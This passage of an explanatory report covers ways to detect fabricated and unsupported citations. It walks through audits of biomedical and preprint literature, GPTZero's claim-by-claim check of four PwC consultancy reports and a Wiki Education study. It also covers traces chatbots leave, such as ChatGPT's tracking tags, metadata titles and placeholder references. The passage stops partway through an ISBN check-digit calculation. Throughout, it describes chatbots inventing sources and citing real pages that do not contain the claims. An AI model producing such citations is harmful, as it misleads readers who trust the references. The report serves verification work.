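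The audit found 4,046 fabricated citations in 2,810 papers. In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 had at least one. That rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026 (up to 18 February). Most affected papers had one or two, but CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes a surgery paper in which 60% of the 30 references checked were made up.

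Three reviewers checked a sample of 500 entries and estimated the precision at 91%, which would make about 360 of the 4,046 mistakes. The team did not measure recall, and the method probably misses many fabrications. An invented paper has no PubMed identifier of its own, so the audit could include it only if the citation had a false identifier or one belonging to another article.

#### The audit with a baseline

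Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references from PubMed Central and from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which host preprints (papers posted before journal publication). Their program searched for each title in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, then used a language model to remove non-academic sources and correct badly extracted titles. It looked up the remaining titles in Google Scholar.

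Some references still had no match, but Zhao and colleagues did not assume that these were fabricated. They compared the share of unmatched references with the baseline from before language models came into wide use. That baseline had been fairly stable until late 2022 and reflected ordinary problems such as garbled titles and sources missing from the databases.

Suppose that 1.2% of references had no match before 2023 and 1.6% had none in 2025. The excess over the baseline would be 0.4 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues call this excess "hallucinated citations". By August 2025 the actual excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. They estimated 146,932 hallucinated citations for 2025, assuming the trends continued to the end of the year.

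A baseline helps because untraceable references existed before chatbots. *GhostCite* (2026) describes one in a paper from the 2022 USENIX Security conference, held before the release of ChatGPT. The reference names a paper from a 2021 conference, but the researchers searched the complete proceedings and did not find it. A simple count would attribute this case to AI, while the baseline treats it as part of the normal error rate.

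The method depends on ordinary errors staying about as common as before. If authors began citing more sources that the databases do not cover, or the databases fell behind in adding new papers, some of the excess would not come from AI. The estimate could also be too low, because the program accepted a title if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited it, so a fabricated reference could pass once enough authors had copied it.

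#### Why the totals differ, and what they say about AI

Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 hallucinated citations in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone, twice the number that Topaz and colleagues found there in more than three years. Topaz's figure, from the *Lancet*, counts individual references that passed a strict series of tests, while Zhao's is a statistical estimate that includes references without identifiers. The true number could lie between them. Both audits show a steep rise from 2024, which is stronger evidence than either total.

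Neither audit proves that AI wrote any particular citation. Practical Neurology notes that Topaz and colleagues could not determine the causes. Besides AI, Topaz and colleagues list deliberate misconduct and paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts) as possible causes. CIDRAP reports that more paper-mill activity and changes in journal indexing may have contributed to the rise.

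Zhao and colleagues found more hallucinated citations in papers whose wording suggested AI use, which is evidence that AI is a major cause of the overall increase. But their method estimates only the size of the excess. If 160 references have no match and the baseline predicts 120, the excess is 40, and the method can't identify which 40. Sakai and colleagues point out that authors can also pick up AI-generated citations without using a chatbot, by copying false entries from Google Scholar or reference-management software.

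### Why consultancy reports are harder to check

Academic databases list few of the web pages and press releases that consultants cite. None of the references in *Transforming Governance* is a journal article. A checker that searches only Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar is unlikely to find the Qualtrics press release, and may flag it as missing or match it to an unrelated paper with a similar title.

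The academic audits largely avoided this problem. Topaz and colleagues excluded 23% of references, mostly websites, books and other material without PubMed identifiers. Zhao and colleagues filtered out references that did not appear academic. İlter put web pages, software and similar sources in a separate category, but still found 79 more among the 326 references that needed a closer look.

Short citations also cause problems. When the authors or journal are missing, AtomGPT's formula uses the title score in their place, so a reference that is only a title, like many in PwC's *Agentic AI*, would be scored entirely on its title. GPTZero's software classifies most citations with only one part as "unknown".

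A web search finds more of these sources but misses those that have gone offline since the consultants cited them, so GPTZero's warning about false positives is especially relevant here.

Zhao and colleagues expect fabricated sources to be more common and harder to detect in government and corporate documents than in science. They did not measure this, and none of the tests described here gives a separate error rate for consulting reports.

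A database checker would have a good chance of catching two of the four fabricated citations in the PwC reports, those on air quality in Riyadh and the self-driving car, because they were attributed to academic journals. The other two, attributed to the World Economic Forum and *MIT Technology Review*, would still need a web search and human judgement.

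## Checking whether the source supports the claim

A search can confirm that a source exists, but someone has to read it to check whether it supports the claim. Four of the 13 claims that GPTZero discusses concern Citizen Pulse, the framework that PwC promotes in *Transforming Governance*. These four claims led to the most serious accusation in the case.

### The steps of a claim check

1. Isolate the claim. Copy the statement next to the footnote mark and split it into parts that could be wrong separately. In *Transforming Governance*, PwC uses one footnote for the statement that two US federal agencies use certain tools and that services have improved as a result. The source has to name the agencies, name the tools and report the improvement. Note where the mark stands, since a mark in the middle of a sentence may cover only the words before it.

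2. Open the source. Use the edition in the citation, because the figures in an annual publication change every year. If the title and the link lead to different works, check both. GPTZero had to do this for "From Bots to Agents" in *Agentic AI*, and found the claim in neither article.

3. Search for the number, name or term, and try several forms. The International Energy Agency (IEA) writes large numbers with a space, so a search for "850,000" misses "850 000". A text search also skips words inside images, so look at the charts separately.

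4. Read the passage around each hit. PwC cited the IEA's 2025 outlook for the size of China's charging network. A search for "12 million" in the outlook's chapter on charging, the IEA's *Charging electric light-duty vehicles*, finds a number of public charging points in China, but it is a projection for 2030.

5. Compare the dates. A source cannot support a claim about something that happened after its publication. The period that the data cover matters too.

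6. Grade the claim:
   - supported: the source contains the claim, or the claim follows from it directly
   - unsupported: the source does not contain the claim
   - contradicted: the source contains something incompatible with the claim

If the source supports some parts of a claim but not others, each part should have its own grade. If the source is behind a paywall or has disappeared, the result should be "not checked".

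"Unsupported" means that the cited source does not support the claim. The claim may still be true, and another source may prove it. A contradiction between the source and the claim is more serious, but the source could be wrong.

### The four governments said to use Citizen Pulse

PwC describes Citizen Pulse as a way for governments to learn in real time what citizens need. It is supposed to combine data from digital platforms, social media and public services instead of relying only on surveys. PwC says "Customer Experience Insights", or CXi, powers the framework, but does not clearly explain what either consists of.

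Most of *Transforming Governance* is about what Citizen Pulse could do, but on page 8 PwC says institutions in four countries already use it.

| Country | PwC's statement | Source in the footnote |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Public institutions use Citizen Pulse data to refine their processes | Homepage of Borger.dk, the public service portal |
| Saudi Arabia | Public institutions use Citizen Pulse to drive reforms | Homepage of Vision 2030, the national reform programme |
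| United States | Agencies such as the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Social Security Administration use Citizen Pulse and CXi | A 2022 press release from the software company Qualtrics |
| Australia | Citizen Pulse helps to keep public services responsive | Homepage of myGov, the public service portal |

GPTZero found no mention of Citizen Pulse in any of the four sources. The Qualtrics press release names neither of the two American agencies. Further research found no public evidence that Denmark or Saudi Arabia uses the framework.

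The sources therefore neither support nor contradict any of the four claims. People use government portals to renew a licence or look up a benefit, and few portals would list the methods of the consultants who worked on them. GPTZero concedes that Denmark could be using the framework without saying so. PwC could easily settle the matter by naming a contract or an agency.

In the Danish, Saudi and Australian entries, the footnote mark follows the name of the portal, such as "Borger.dk", and the later sentence about Citizen Pulse has no mark. PwC may have meant these footnotes only as links to the portals, in which case it gave no source for its claims about Citizen Pulse in three of the four countries. The mark comes at the end of the claim only in the American entry, so that entry is the clearest case of a cited source that doesn't support the claim.

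Checking footnotes also misses claims that have no footnote. On page 13, PwC writes that regions with "AI-enabled Citizen Pulse systems" have had more reliable services and fewer complaints about utilities. It names no region and cites no source. GPTZero calls this claim "almost certainly fake" because it could find no country that had adopted the framework.

GPTZero did not test the entries for Singapore and Colombia because it considered them too vague. That is fair for Colombia, where PwC mentions only surveys and feedback. But PwC says that the authorities in Singapore use "CXi data" to adjust services, which is about as specific as the Danish claim.

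### Whether PwC invented the product

GPTZero concluded that PwC had apparently made up both the product and its dealings with the four governments. There is much better evidence that the dealings were made up than that the product was.

A consulting framework is a named method that a firm can create by describing it in a report, so the first description will have no earlier mentions online. PwC's *Citizen Pulse*, the web page that offers the report for download, promotes the framework in the same terms and lists staff to contact. This suggests that PwC Middle East intended to sell the framework, though it does not prove that anyone has built or bought it.

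GPTZero also found some evidence that PwC Australia ran surveys under the name Citizen Pulse between 2018 and 2023, including one in New South Wales. PwC has since removed the landing page and the final report.

Part of this history is still online in PwC Australia's *Bringing all citizens on the digital journey* (2022), which draws on citizen "pulse check" surveys. In 2018, twice in 2020 and again in January 2022, PwC's Centre for Citizen Research asked a large, representative sample of Australians about their trust in government and experiences of public services.

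These were opinion polls that PwC conducted itself. PwC Australia says they were meant to help inform the delivery of government services. They do not show that a government used Citizen Pulse, and polls are the traditional method that PwC Middle East says its framework goes beyond. GPTZero found no apparent connection between the polls and the framework.

How much the surveys help PwC depends on what "Citizen Pulse" means. GPTZero considers three possibilities:

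- If it is PwC's own system for analysing live data from many sources, which is how the report mostly describes it, there is no public evidence that any of the four countries uses it.
- If it is a survey, PwC ran something similar in Australia. The other three claims still have no support.
- If it covers any method of collecting and analysing feedback from citizens, including other companies' products, most governments use it in some form. The claims are then nearly true but say nothing about PwC.

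PwC switches between these meanings. In the American entry, it says agencies use Citizen Pulse through Qualtrics, another company's software, which makes sense only with the broadest meaning. On page 9, it writes, without capitals, about "capturing the citizen pulse", a process it says began with surveys. Elsewhere, it describes Citizen Pulse as a four-stage framework.

The surveys therefore weaken the charge that the product was invented, because PwC had used a similar name and idea years before ChatGPT existed. They may also explain the Australian claim. PwC's entry mentions Service NSW, the New South Wales government's service agency, and a writer or a chatbot could have misreported a PwC survey there as the government's use of a PwC product. The surveys don't support or explain the claims about Denmark, Saudi Arabia and the United States.

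Press reports rarely included this qualification. The Decoder's *PwC has allegedly published AI-generated reports containing false or fabricated sources*, for example, states that no evidence supports the claims about the four governments, without mentioning the Australian surveys.

### Nine claims in the other three reports

For each of the other reports, GPTZero picked three claims and compared them with their sources. It gave all nine the verdict "not supported". The table gives more detail. Every claim except the 13 million figure would be graded "unsupported".

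| Report | What PwC cites the source for | Source | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A chart of new car sales by level of automation | World Economic Forum report on Saudi Arabia | Neither the chart nor its data are there |
| 2 | A graphic of "global megatrends" | Statement by the German bus association | None of the claims are there |
| 2 | A Chinese charging network of "almost 13m" | IEA outlook for 2025 | 3.58 million public points, according to GPTZero |
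| 3 | AI-driven security tools and regional governments' cybersecurity rules | United Nations press release from 2020 | About rules for vehicle manufacturers, with no mention of either |
| 3 | A figure for 60% of US electric-car owners | An academic survey and a newspaper article | The figure is in neither |
| 3 | A statement about batteries | Web page on US packaging laws | About packaging only |
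| 4 | A PwC survey of chief executives | VentureBeat article | No mention of the survey |
| 4 | "Thinking fast" and "slow reasoning" in AI models | "From Bots to Agents" | Not in the linked article or the one in the title |
| 4 | NVIDIA's Clara platform | Article on the Mayo Clinic's use of AI | No mention of the platform |

#### China's 13 million charging points

In *Shaping the GCC mobility landscape*, PwC writes that China has the world's largest charging network, "with almost 13m". The sentence gives no unit for the figure. The footnote leads to the IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2025*.

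The IEA counted more than 5 million public charging points worldwide at the end of 2024, with about 65% of them, or roughly 3.3 million, in China. Its *Global EV Outlook 2026* put the Chinese total for the same date at nearly 3.4 million. GPTZero's figure of 3.58 million is slightly higher, but the difference hardly matters. If PwC meant public charging points, its own source contradicts the claim.

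GPTZero's theory that an AI tool confused charging points with car sales is weaker. It relies on IEA data from 2026, which GPTZero reads as showing 13 million electric cars sold in China since 2010.

The IEA's other figures rule out a total that low. At the end of 2025, China had over 4.7 million public charging points and ten electric cars and vans for each of them:

4.7 million × 10 = 47 million vehicles

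China cannot have had 47 million electric vehicles on its roads if buyers had bought only 13 million since 2010. Thirteen million is about right for a single year's sales, since PwC gives nearly 13 million for 2024. GPTZero accused PwC of misreading a chart, but it probably misread one itself by taking one year's sales in a chart starting in 2010 as the total for the whole period.

GPTZero also relied on the wrong edition of the outlook, using the 2026 edition when PwC had cited the 2025 one. The 2026 edition contains fuel prices from April 2026, while PwC's newest dated reference is from November 2025.

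The number could have got into the report in other ways. For example, the writer may have repeated the sales figure from the previous sentence, or someone could have mistaken the IEA chapter's projection of over 12 million public charging points in China by 2030 for the current total.

The third possibility is that PwC's number includes private chargers. The IEA estimates that the world had more than 43 million private charging points in 2025, about a third of them, or roughly 14 million, in China. If private points grew as fast as public ones that year, China had about 10 million at the end of 2024. Adding the 3.4 million public points gives around 14 million, which is close to PwC's figure. This is a rough estimate, but it means the number could be approximately right and the footnote wrong.

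PwC has since changed the sentence. The revised report, marked "Last reviewed: August 2026", gives the size of the network as "almost 3m" and cites the same outlook. This is still wrong, because the public network is well above 3 million according to the IEA's figures. If the original number included private chargers, it was reasonable and the correction introduced an error.

#### The German bus association

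PwC's graphic of "global megatrends" includes figures on carbon emissions, road deaths and the growth of cities. Its only footnote cites a statement by the Bundesverband Deutscher Omnibusunternehmen, the German bus and coach association. According to GPTZero, the statement is entirely in German, supports none of the graphic's claims and seems unrelated to it.

One item in the graphic is a forecast that Germany will be short of 87,000 public transport drivers by 2030, and a bus association is an obvious place to look for such a number. Perhaps somebody meant to cite the association for this item alone and picked the wrong document. Even the right document would have left the figures on emissions, deaths and cities without a source.

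In the revised copy, PwC replaced the footnote with four new ones, for the driver shortage, emissions, road deaths and urban growth. It also raised the share of people who will live in cities by 2050 from 68% to 70%. PwC evidently kept the graphic and looked for sources that fitted it. Sources found this way can be good, but they do not show where the original numbers came from.

#### Packaging laws cited for batteries

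PwC's *Building a cyber-resilient eMobility ecosystem* cites a web page on "extended producer responsibility" in the United States to support a statement about batteries. Such laws make manufacturers pay for handling their products once they become waste. They can apply to batteries, but GPTZero found that the page covers only state proposals on packaging.

Someone who searched the page for "extended producer responsibility" would find the term and might accept the citation. They would see the mismatch only by reading the surrounding text.

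#### The survey in the VentureBeat article

The first footnote in *Agentic AI* is attached to a percentage from PwC's own 27th annual survey of chief executives. The footnote cites an article explaining what AI agents are, from the technology news outlet VentureBeat. GPTZero found neither the survey nor the percentage in the article.

GPTZero's article gives the figure as 73%, while The Next Web and Al Bayan give 70%. PwC's Japanese translation of the report also gives 73%, so that is the number to check. The 70% may be rounded, or it may be the result for a different group of executives in the same survey.

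The translation confirms only what PwC wrote. A reader would have to open the survey to check whether 73% is correct. PwC names the survey in the sentence, so this claim is one of the easiest to repair. The statement may well be true, even though the footnote cites the wrong source.

#### The Mayo Clinic and NVIDIA

PwC also cites an article about the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, for a statement involving Clara, the chipmaker NVIDIA's medical AI platform. GPTZero did not find any mention of Clara in the article.

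The Mayo Clinic announced a collaboration with NVIDIA in January 2025, about three months after PwC published the report in October 2024, so the announcement cannot have been PwC's evidence. Anyone who searches for the two names today will find that announcement and may conclude that PwC was right. The two organisations could have worked together earlier, but PwC's footnote does not show that they did.

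### Real sources in AI-written Wikipedia articles

GPTZero's examples show what unsupported citations look like but not how common they are in AI-written text. A better indication comes from *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* by Wiki Education, which trains new Wikipedia editors, many of them students.

It ran the 3,078 articles that its participants had created since 2022 through Pangram, an AI text detector. Pangram flagged 178 of them, none from before the launch of ChatGPT. About half the staff then spent a month in the summer of 2025 reading these articles and checking their sources.

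Wiki Education had expected to find many invented sources, but only 7% of the flagged articles, about 12, contained any. More than two thirds, at least 119, failed verification, meaning that they cited a real and relevant source for a plausible sentence, but the information was not in the source. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every sentence with a citation had this problem.

A perfect citation checker would thus have found nothing wrong with the sources of 93% of the articles. Most of the text that the staff eventually removed had looked acceptable on a quick reading.

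The staff read only the articles that Pangram had flagged, so the study has no comparable failure rate for articles that people wrote themselves. Some of the failures may have nothing to do with AI, because people also cite sources carelessly. The articles date from 2022 to 2025, and newer chatbots may do better or worse. The percentages are shares of articles with at least one problem, not shares of individual citations, so they don't apply directly to PwC's footnotes.

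The pattern is still the same as in the PwC reports, where GPTZero found more unsupported citations than fabricated ones. It also fits how chatbots with web search work, since they usually link to pages that exist.

### Why this check takes longer

A program can look up a reference in seconds because it only has to match a few details to a record. Checking a claim takes longer because it requires finding the relevant passage and understanding it.

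This step takes more checks, because one source may be cited for several claims and one claim may have several sources. For the figure on US electric-car owners, GPTZero had to read an academic survey and an article in the Indian newspaper *The Hindu*. Sources can also be long, technical or in another language.

It also takes more work to show that a source doesn't support a claim than to show that it does. A checker can confirm a claim from one passage, but has to search the whole source, including charts, appendices and footnotes, before rejecting it. At 15 minutes for each of the roughly 104 source entries in the PwC reports, a full check would take about 26 hours, even if each source were cited for only one claim.

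Wiki Education found that its staff spent far longer cleaning up the articles than the editors had probably spent creating them. It concluded that researching and writing the articles from scratch would have been quicker than trying to verify the AI-generated versions. It now lets flagged text back into Wikipedia only if the student's instructor confirms that the text is accurate and that the cited sources contain the specific facts.

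Checking whether a source supports the claim takes longer than checking whether it exists, but it can catch errors that an existence check misses. Anyone short of time can start with exact numbers, named customers and surprising statements, which are easy to search for and do the most damage if wrong.

### Why nine failures out of nine are not an error rate

All nine claims that GPTZero tested in reports 2, 3 and 4 failed, but GPTZero says it chose to highlight three claims per report that were unrelated to their source or contradicted by it. The nine failures therefore don't show what share of all the footnotes in those reports are bad.

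The examples show that at least three of the 37 sources in *Shaping the GCC mobility landscape* (8%) and three of the 32 in *Agentic AI* (9%) have a problem of this kind. The true shares could be much higher.

Random selection would have made even three claims informative. If 37% of a report's footnotes were bad, three footnotes picked at random would all fail only about 5% of the time:

0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 ≈ 0.05

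Three failures from a random draw would therefore suggest that the true share was higher than 37%. GPTZero's selection allows no such conclusion.

To measure the error rate properly, a researcher would pair each claim with each source cited for it, draw a random sample of the pairs and grade them by rules set in advance. A second person should grade the same pairs without seeing the first results. The sample would have to be fairly large. If 6 out of 30 pairs failed, the best estimate would be 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 10% and 37%.

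PwC's revision suggests that there were errors beyond GPTZero's examples. In the original mobility report, PwC said that more than 90% of the population of the Gulf states would live in urban areas by 2035. In the revised copy, PwC gives the year as 2050 and cites the same source. GPTZero does not mention this claim in its article. PwC also replaced sources that GPTZero had not criticised, including those for China's robotaxi companies and for transport emissions in the Gulf, but it may simply have found better ones.

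## Reading the traces chatbots leave in links and references

People who copy a link or a passage from a chatbot sometimes copy bits of code along with it. GPTZero lists two such traces in the PwC reports: the tag "utm_source=chatgpt.com" in one link, and titles that came from the hidden data of web pages. A trace is evidence of how a reference got into a report, but it doesn't show whether the source exists or supports the claim.

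### The parts of a web address

Suppose that a magazine article has this address:

`www.example.com/news/grid-attacks?page=2&utm_source=chatgpt.com`

| Part | In the example | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | www.example.com | Identifies the website |
| Path | /news/grid-attacks | Identifies the article on that website |
| Question mark | ? | Marks the start of the parameters |
| Parameter | page=2 | Asks for the second page of the article |
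| Ampersand | & | Separates one parameter from the next |
| Tracking parameter | utm_source=chatgpt.com | Records where the visitor came from |

The browser uses the domain to find the server and sends it the path and the parameters. The server's software acts on the parameters it recognises and normally ignores the rest. Here it recognises "page" and returns the second page of the article. It ignores "utm_source", so the reader gets the same text with or without the tag. The browser never contacts chatgpt.com, because that name comes after the question mark.

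Only the website's statistics program, such as Google Analytics, uses the tag, to count the visit as one from ChatGPT. Marketers invented such tags long before chatbots, to find out which newsletter or advertisement brought a visitor. "UTM" stands for Urchin Tracking Module, and there are five standard UTM parameters, none of which changes the destination page, according to eSEOspace's *Decoding Analytics*, a marketing company's guide.

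Anyone can test this by deleting only the tag and loading the page again. Without "page=2", the example would open the first page of the article. Some websites put the article's number in a parameter, so a link cut off at the question mark may open the wrong page or none at all.

### Who adds the tag, and why

OpenAI's *Publishers and Developers*, a help page that was online in July 2026, tells website owners that ChatGPT "automatically includes" the tag in its links so that they can measure how many visitors ChatGPT search sends them. Without the tag, these visits often appear in the statistics as "direct", as if the visitor had typed the address, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT adds UTM parameters to more links for better analytics tracking*. OpenAI never presented the tag as a label for AI-written text.

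At first, ChatGPT tagged the citations in its answers but not the additional sources listed under "More". It began tagging those too in June 2025, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Updates To Improve Tracking In Analytics With More UTM Parameters* (2025), which credits the marketing consultant Glenn Gabe with noticing the change. Until then, *Your AI Traffic Is Hiding*, a guide by the marketing agency Seer Interactive, had told readers to distinguish between the two kinds of link.

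PwC's *Building a cyber-resilient eMobility ecosystem* has no dated references later than 2024, so PwC probably collected many of the sources before June 2025. Any that it took from the "More" list at that time would have had no tag.

### What the tag in PwC's report proves

The tag is in reference 4 of that report, the Energy Monitor article on cyber threats to the energy sector. Energy Monitor published the article in February 2021, and OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until November 2022, so the original address cannot have included the tag. Somebody could have typed it in by hand, but there is no obvious reason to, so the link almost certainly came from ChatGPT at some point.

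GPTZero says the tag indicates that the address "was generated by ChatGPT", which goes slightly too far because "generated" suggests an invented source. Energy Monitor created the address, and ChatGPT supplied it with the tag attached.

The link could have reached the report in several ways:

- An employee used ChatGPT as a search engine, opened the article, read it and copied the address from the browser.
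- An employee had already written the sentence and asked ChatGPT for a source to support it.
- An employee asked ChatGPT to write a passage with references and pasted all of it into the draft.
- An employee copied the reference from a colleague's notes or another document, without knowing that it had come from ChatGPT.

The tag can't show that AI wrote the text or that nobody read the source, because it would look the same if a person had read the source and written the text. Wikipedia's editors, who often find these tags in articles, treat them as near-certain evidence that somebody used ChatGPT, but not as proof that it wrote the text. They can check an article's edit history to see whether a sentence was there before its link. A published PDF has no edit history, but PwC's drafts might show which came first.

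The end of the address may contain a small clue in PwC's favour. A second parameter, "cf-view", follows the tag, and OpenAI's help page does not mention it. Its origin is uncertain, but if Energy Monitor's website added it when the article loaded, somebody must have opened the article before copying the address, rather than pasting the link straight from the chatbot. They could still have read the article carelessly.

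#### A tagged link usually leads to a real page

ChatGPT tags links to pages its web search finds, and those pages usually exist. The tagged Energy Monitor article exists, and its subject fits a report on cyberattacks. The fabricated paper on air quality in Riyadh is in the same list but has an ordinary DOI link without a tag.

None of the four citations that GPTZero judged to be fabricated has a tag. A reader who checked only tagged links would have missed all four and checked one of the report's better references instead.

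### Which chatbots tag their links

Besides "utm_source=chatgpt.com", Wikipedia's editors have found "utm_source=openai" in links from ChatGPT, and different tags in links from Microsoft's Copilot and xAI's Grok. They see UTM parameters less often in links from Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude.

In early September 2026, Google began adding UTM tags to the URLs that Gemini cites, but it seems to have stopped around 28 September, according to Schwartz (2026) in *Gemini Stops Adding UTM Parameters To Cited URLs*. Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode, which answer questions inside its search engine, leave no distinctive trace. As of April 2026, visits from both looked the same in Google Analytics as visits from ordinary Google searches, according to *AI traffic source reference* by SearchPilot, a marketing software company.

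| Service | Tag | Situation in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | utm_source=chatgpt.com or utm_source=openai | Unreliable since October |
| Copilot | utm_source=copilot.com | Appears in some links |
| Grok | referrer=grok.com | Appears in some links |
| Gemini | UTM parameters | Stopped around 28 September |
| Claude | UTM parameters | Uncommon |
| Google AI Overviews and AI Mode | None known | Visits look like ordinary searches |

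Website owners can also recognise visitors from chatbots by the referrer, the address of the page a visitor has just left, which a browser can send to the site. According to SearchPilot, statistics programs can trace about 70% of mobile visits from the AI search engine Perplexity this way, and 9% of those from Gemini. The referrer doesn't help someone checking footnotes, because the browser sends it separately and it never becomes part of the linked page's address.

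#### ChatGPT's missing tags in October 2026

ChatGPT stopped tagging its links in October 2026, apparently with the release of the GPT-6 model. Schwartz (2026) reported the change on 14 October in *OpenAI Removes UTM Parameters From ChatGPT Results* but did not know whether OpenAI had intended it.

The best evidence comes from Cedric Huesler of the software company Adobe, whom Schwartz quotes. Huesler looked at about 500 web pages that had been getting at least 5% of their visits from ChatGPT, and compared 9–13 October with the week before. Recorded visits from ChatGPT fell by 31,000 a day, while direct visits to the same pages rose by 26,000. On mobile devices, the share of direct visitors who saw the consent banner, which appears to people new to a site, rose from 36% to 44%, closer to the 55% among ChatGPT visitors. Most of the missing visitors therefore probably still came from ChatGPT,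 but without a tag. Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Traffic Drop Appears To Be A Tracking Problem*, reports that other analysts also blamed untagged links.

Accounts differ on how long the problem lasted. Dobler (2026), in *ChatGPT-Traffic*, an article for the German web design magazine Dr. Web, called it an error that had lasted a week. 数码评审团 (2026), in *ChatGPT外链不带来源信息了，做SEO的AI渠道归因该怎么做？*, a Chinese article from 4 December, describes the tags as unreliable since 9 October on computers and 29 October on mobile devices. Dobler was writing on 16 October, so both could be right if OpenAI fixed the fault and it came back. The Chinese article is the weaker source because it attributes what are evidently Huesler's figures to "Indexly Research", so it may have got other details wrong too.

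Anyone checking a report from late 2026 should therefore expect fewer tags, even if its writers used ChatGPT as much as before. The change cannot have affected the four PwC reports, which came out earlier.

### Why a missing tag proves nothing

Even when ChatGPT tagged its links reliably, a tag could easily disappear before publication. An author can delete it, some browsers and privacy tools remove tracking parameters automatically, and copy editors often shorten long addresses because they look untidy. A reference that gives only a DOI or a title has no place for a tag.

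People who want to hide their use of a chatbot have the most reason to remove its tags, so the tags that remain mostly come from people who didn't know about them or saw nothing to hide. The tag in PwC's report and the duplicated author name in the same reference both suggest that nobody tidied up the reference list before publication, though a person could have duplicated the name without using a chatbot.

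A link can also carry a ChatGPT tag even though the author who published it never used ChatGPT, because tags stay attached when people pass links on. Someone who copies an address from a post on the social network Bluesky may copy a tag naming Bluesky without having an account there. A ChatGPT tag can spread in the same way through emails, shared documents and other people's bibliographies.

Website owners may add to the confusion. 数码评审团 advises them to put their own tracking parameters on pages that ChatGPT is likely to cite, because the tags ChatGPT adds automatically are no longer dependable. If a website put ChatGPT's name in links that other visitors could copy, the tag would no longer show that a link had come from ChatGPT. Any website could do this, because a tag is ordinary text that no one verifies.

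### Titles taken from hidden metadata

The other trace GPTZero found is in *Agentic AI*. A web page has a title in its HTML code, separate from the headline that readers see. Browsers show this title on the tab, and search engines often use it in their results. It is part of the page's metadata, which is information about the page mainly for software. Many websites form the title by joining the headline and the site's name with a vertical bar ("|").

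The first reference in PwC's report is "Agentic AI: A deep dive into the future of automation | VentureBeat". Somebody copying the headline by hand would be unlikely to add the bar, so the title probably came from the page's metadata. GPTZero found titles like this in many of the report's references and counts them as a sign of AI use.

The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission to improve recording of AI use* (2026), a press release, shows how such titles arise. The page's browser title is the headline followed by "| News | European Ombudsman", while its hidden titles for social networks and library catalogues contain only the headline. A program that cites the page will include the bars only if it reads the browser title.

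#### Innocent causes

A chatbot with web search may receive the browser title from the search engine and repeat it in a reference. Ordinary software can do the same:

- A citation manager, a program that stores references and formats bibliographies, often imports the title from a page's metadata.
- A browser uses the hidden title as the name of a bookmark.
- Some programs turn a pasted web address into a link with the page's title as its text.

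The reference list in *Agentic AI* looks like the result of the last of these, because it is little more than hyperlinked titles. PwC's staff could have produced it by pasting addresses into a document, without using AI.

GPTZero accepts that citation managers can cause some ambiguous errors, such as a detail that appears twice in one citation. It does not apply the same caution to the metadata titles, which citation managers could also have produced. The bars suggest that some program supplied the title but not which one, so they are much weaker evidence than the ChatGPT tag, which identifies the program.

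A metadata title is also a weak sign that the source is real, since it normally comes from an existing page. For example, the VentureBeat article exists, although it doesn't support PwC's claim.

#### Hidden titles that look like mistakes

Like a bar, a hyphen or underscore before a site's name can be a sign of a metadata title. Dr. Web uses a hyphen, and the Chinese site that published the article on missing tags uses an underscore. Some metadata titles have no site name but differ from the headline. On the page about ChatGPT's missing tags, Schwartz uses "Removes" in the metadata title and "Drops" in the headline.

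A checker who compared a citation of that article with the visible headline might conclude that a chatbot had paraphrased the title, which is one of the errors in GPTZero's definition of a vibe citation. The checker can avoid this mistake by searching for the word "title" in the page's source code, which most desktop browsers can show. If the citation's wording appears there, it was not invented.

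### Other traces in Wikipedia's guide

Wikipedia's volunteer editors deal with a large amount of AI-written text and keep a public guide to recognising it. The Decoder's *Here's how to spot AI writing according to Wikipedia editors* summarises the guide. Much of it is about style, but some of the signs are pieces of chatbot output that users forgot to remove.

| Trace | Example | Probable origin |
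|---|---|---|
| Search label | turn0search0 | ChatGPT's internal name for a search result |
| Citation code | oaicite | ChatGPT's internal code for a citation |
| Placeholder date | 2025-XX-XX | A date for the user to fill in |
| Placeholder address | INSERT_SOURCE_URL_30 | A link for the user to fill in |
| Return arrow | ↩ | A button that leads from a footnote back to the text |

#### Labels and codes

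ChatGPT has been leaving "turn0search0" in copied text since February 2025, according to The Decoder. The label seems to refer to the first result of the first search in a conversation, counting from zero. ChatGPT's software should replace it with a clickable link. If that fails, or if the user copies the text in a way that loses the link, the label remains.

The code "oaicite", which often appears with the word "contentReference", has a similar cause. Wikipedia's editors consider such codes unambiguous signs of chatbot use, and other chatbots have their own versions.

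A label or code in the middle of a sentence is stronger evidence than a tag in a link. A person can copy a tagged link from ChatGPT and still write all the text themselves, but "turn0search0" normally comes with text that the chatbot produced. Even so, the code doesn't show whether ChatGPT wrote the passage or only edited it. The return arrow is much weaker evidence, because many ordinary websites put one after their footnotes.

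#### Placeholders

A chatbot that lacks a detail sometimes writes a placeholder for the user to fill in. A reference that somebody added to a Wikipedia article in December 2025 had the address "INSERT_SOURCE_URL_30", the publisher "SOURCE_PUBLISHER" and the date "2022-11-XX". Another article had "PASTE_SPOTIFY_TRACK_URL_HERE" where the link should have been.

Unlike a tag, a placeholder address is good evidence that nobody checked the finished reference, because there is no page to open. It is weaker evidence of AI use, because people also leave gaps in drafts and forget to fill them, and Wikipedia has its own templates with text for editors to replace. Instructions in capitals with underscores look more like a chatbot's work than a note such as "add link" does.

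Invented numbers can be placeholders too. One reference in the guide has the book number (ISBN) 979-8-987654321-0, in which nine digits count down from 9 to 1. It also has 14 digits, one more than a modern ISBN.

A less obvious fake may fail a calculation. The last digit of a 13-digit ISBN depends on the first twelve, which are multiplied alternately by 1 and 3 and then added together. The last digit must bring the total to a multiple of ten. For 9780470521571, the number in a textbook citation written by ChatGPT, the first twelve digits give:

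9 + 21 + 8 + 0 + 4 + 21 + 0 + 15 + 2 + 3 + 5 + 21 = 109

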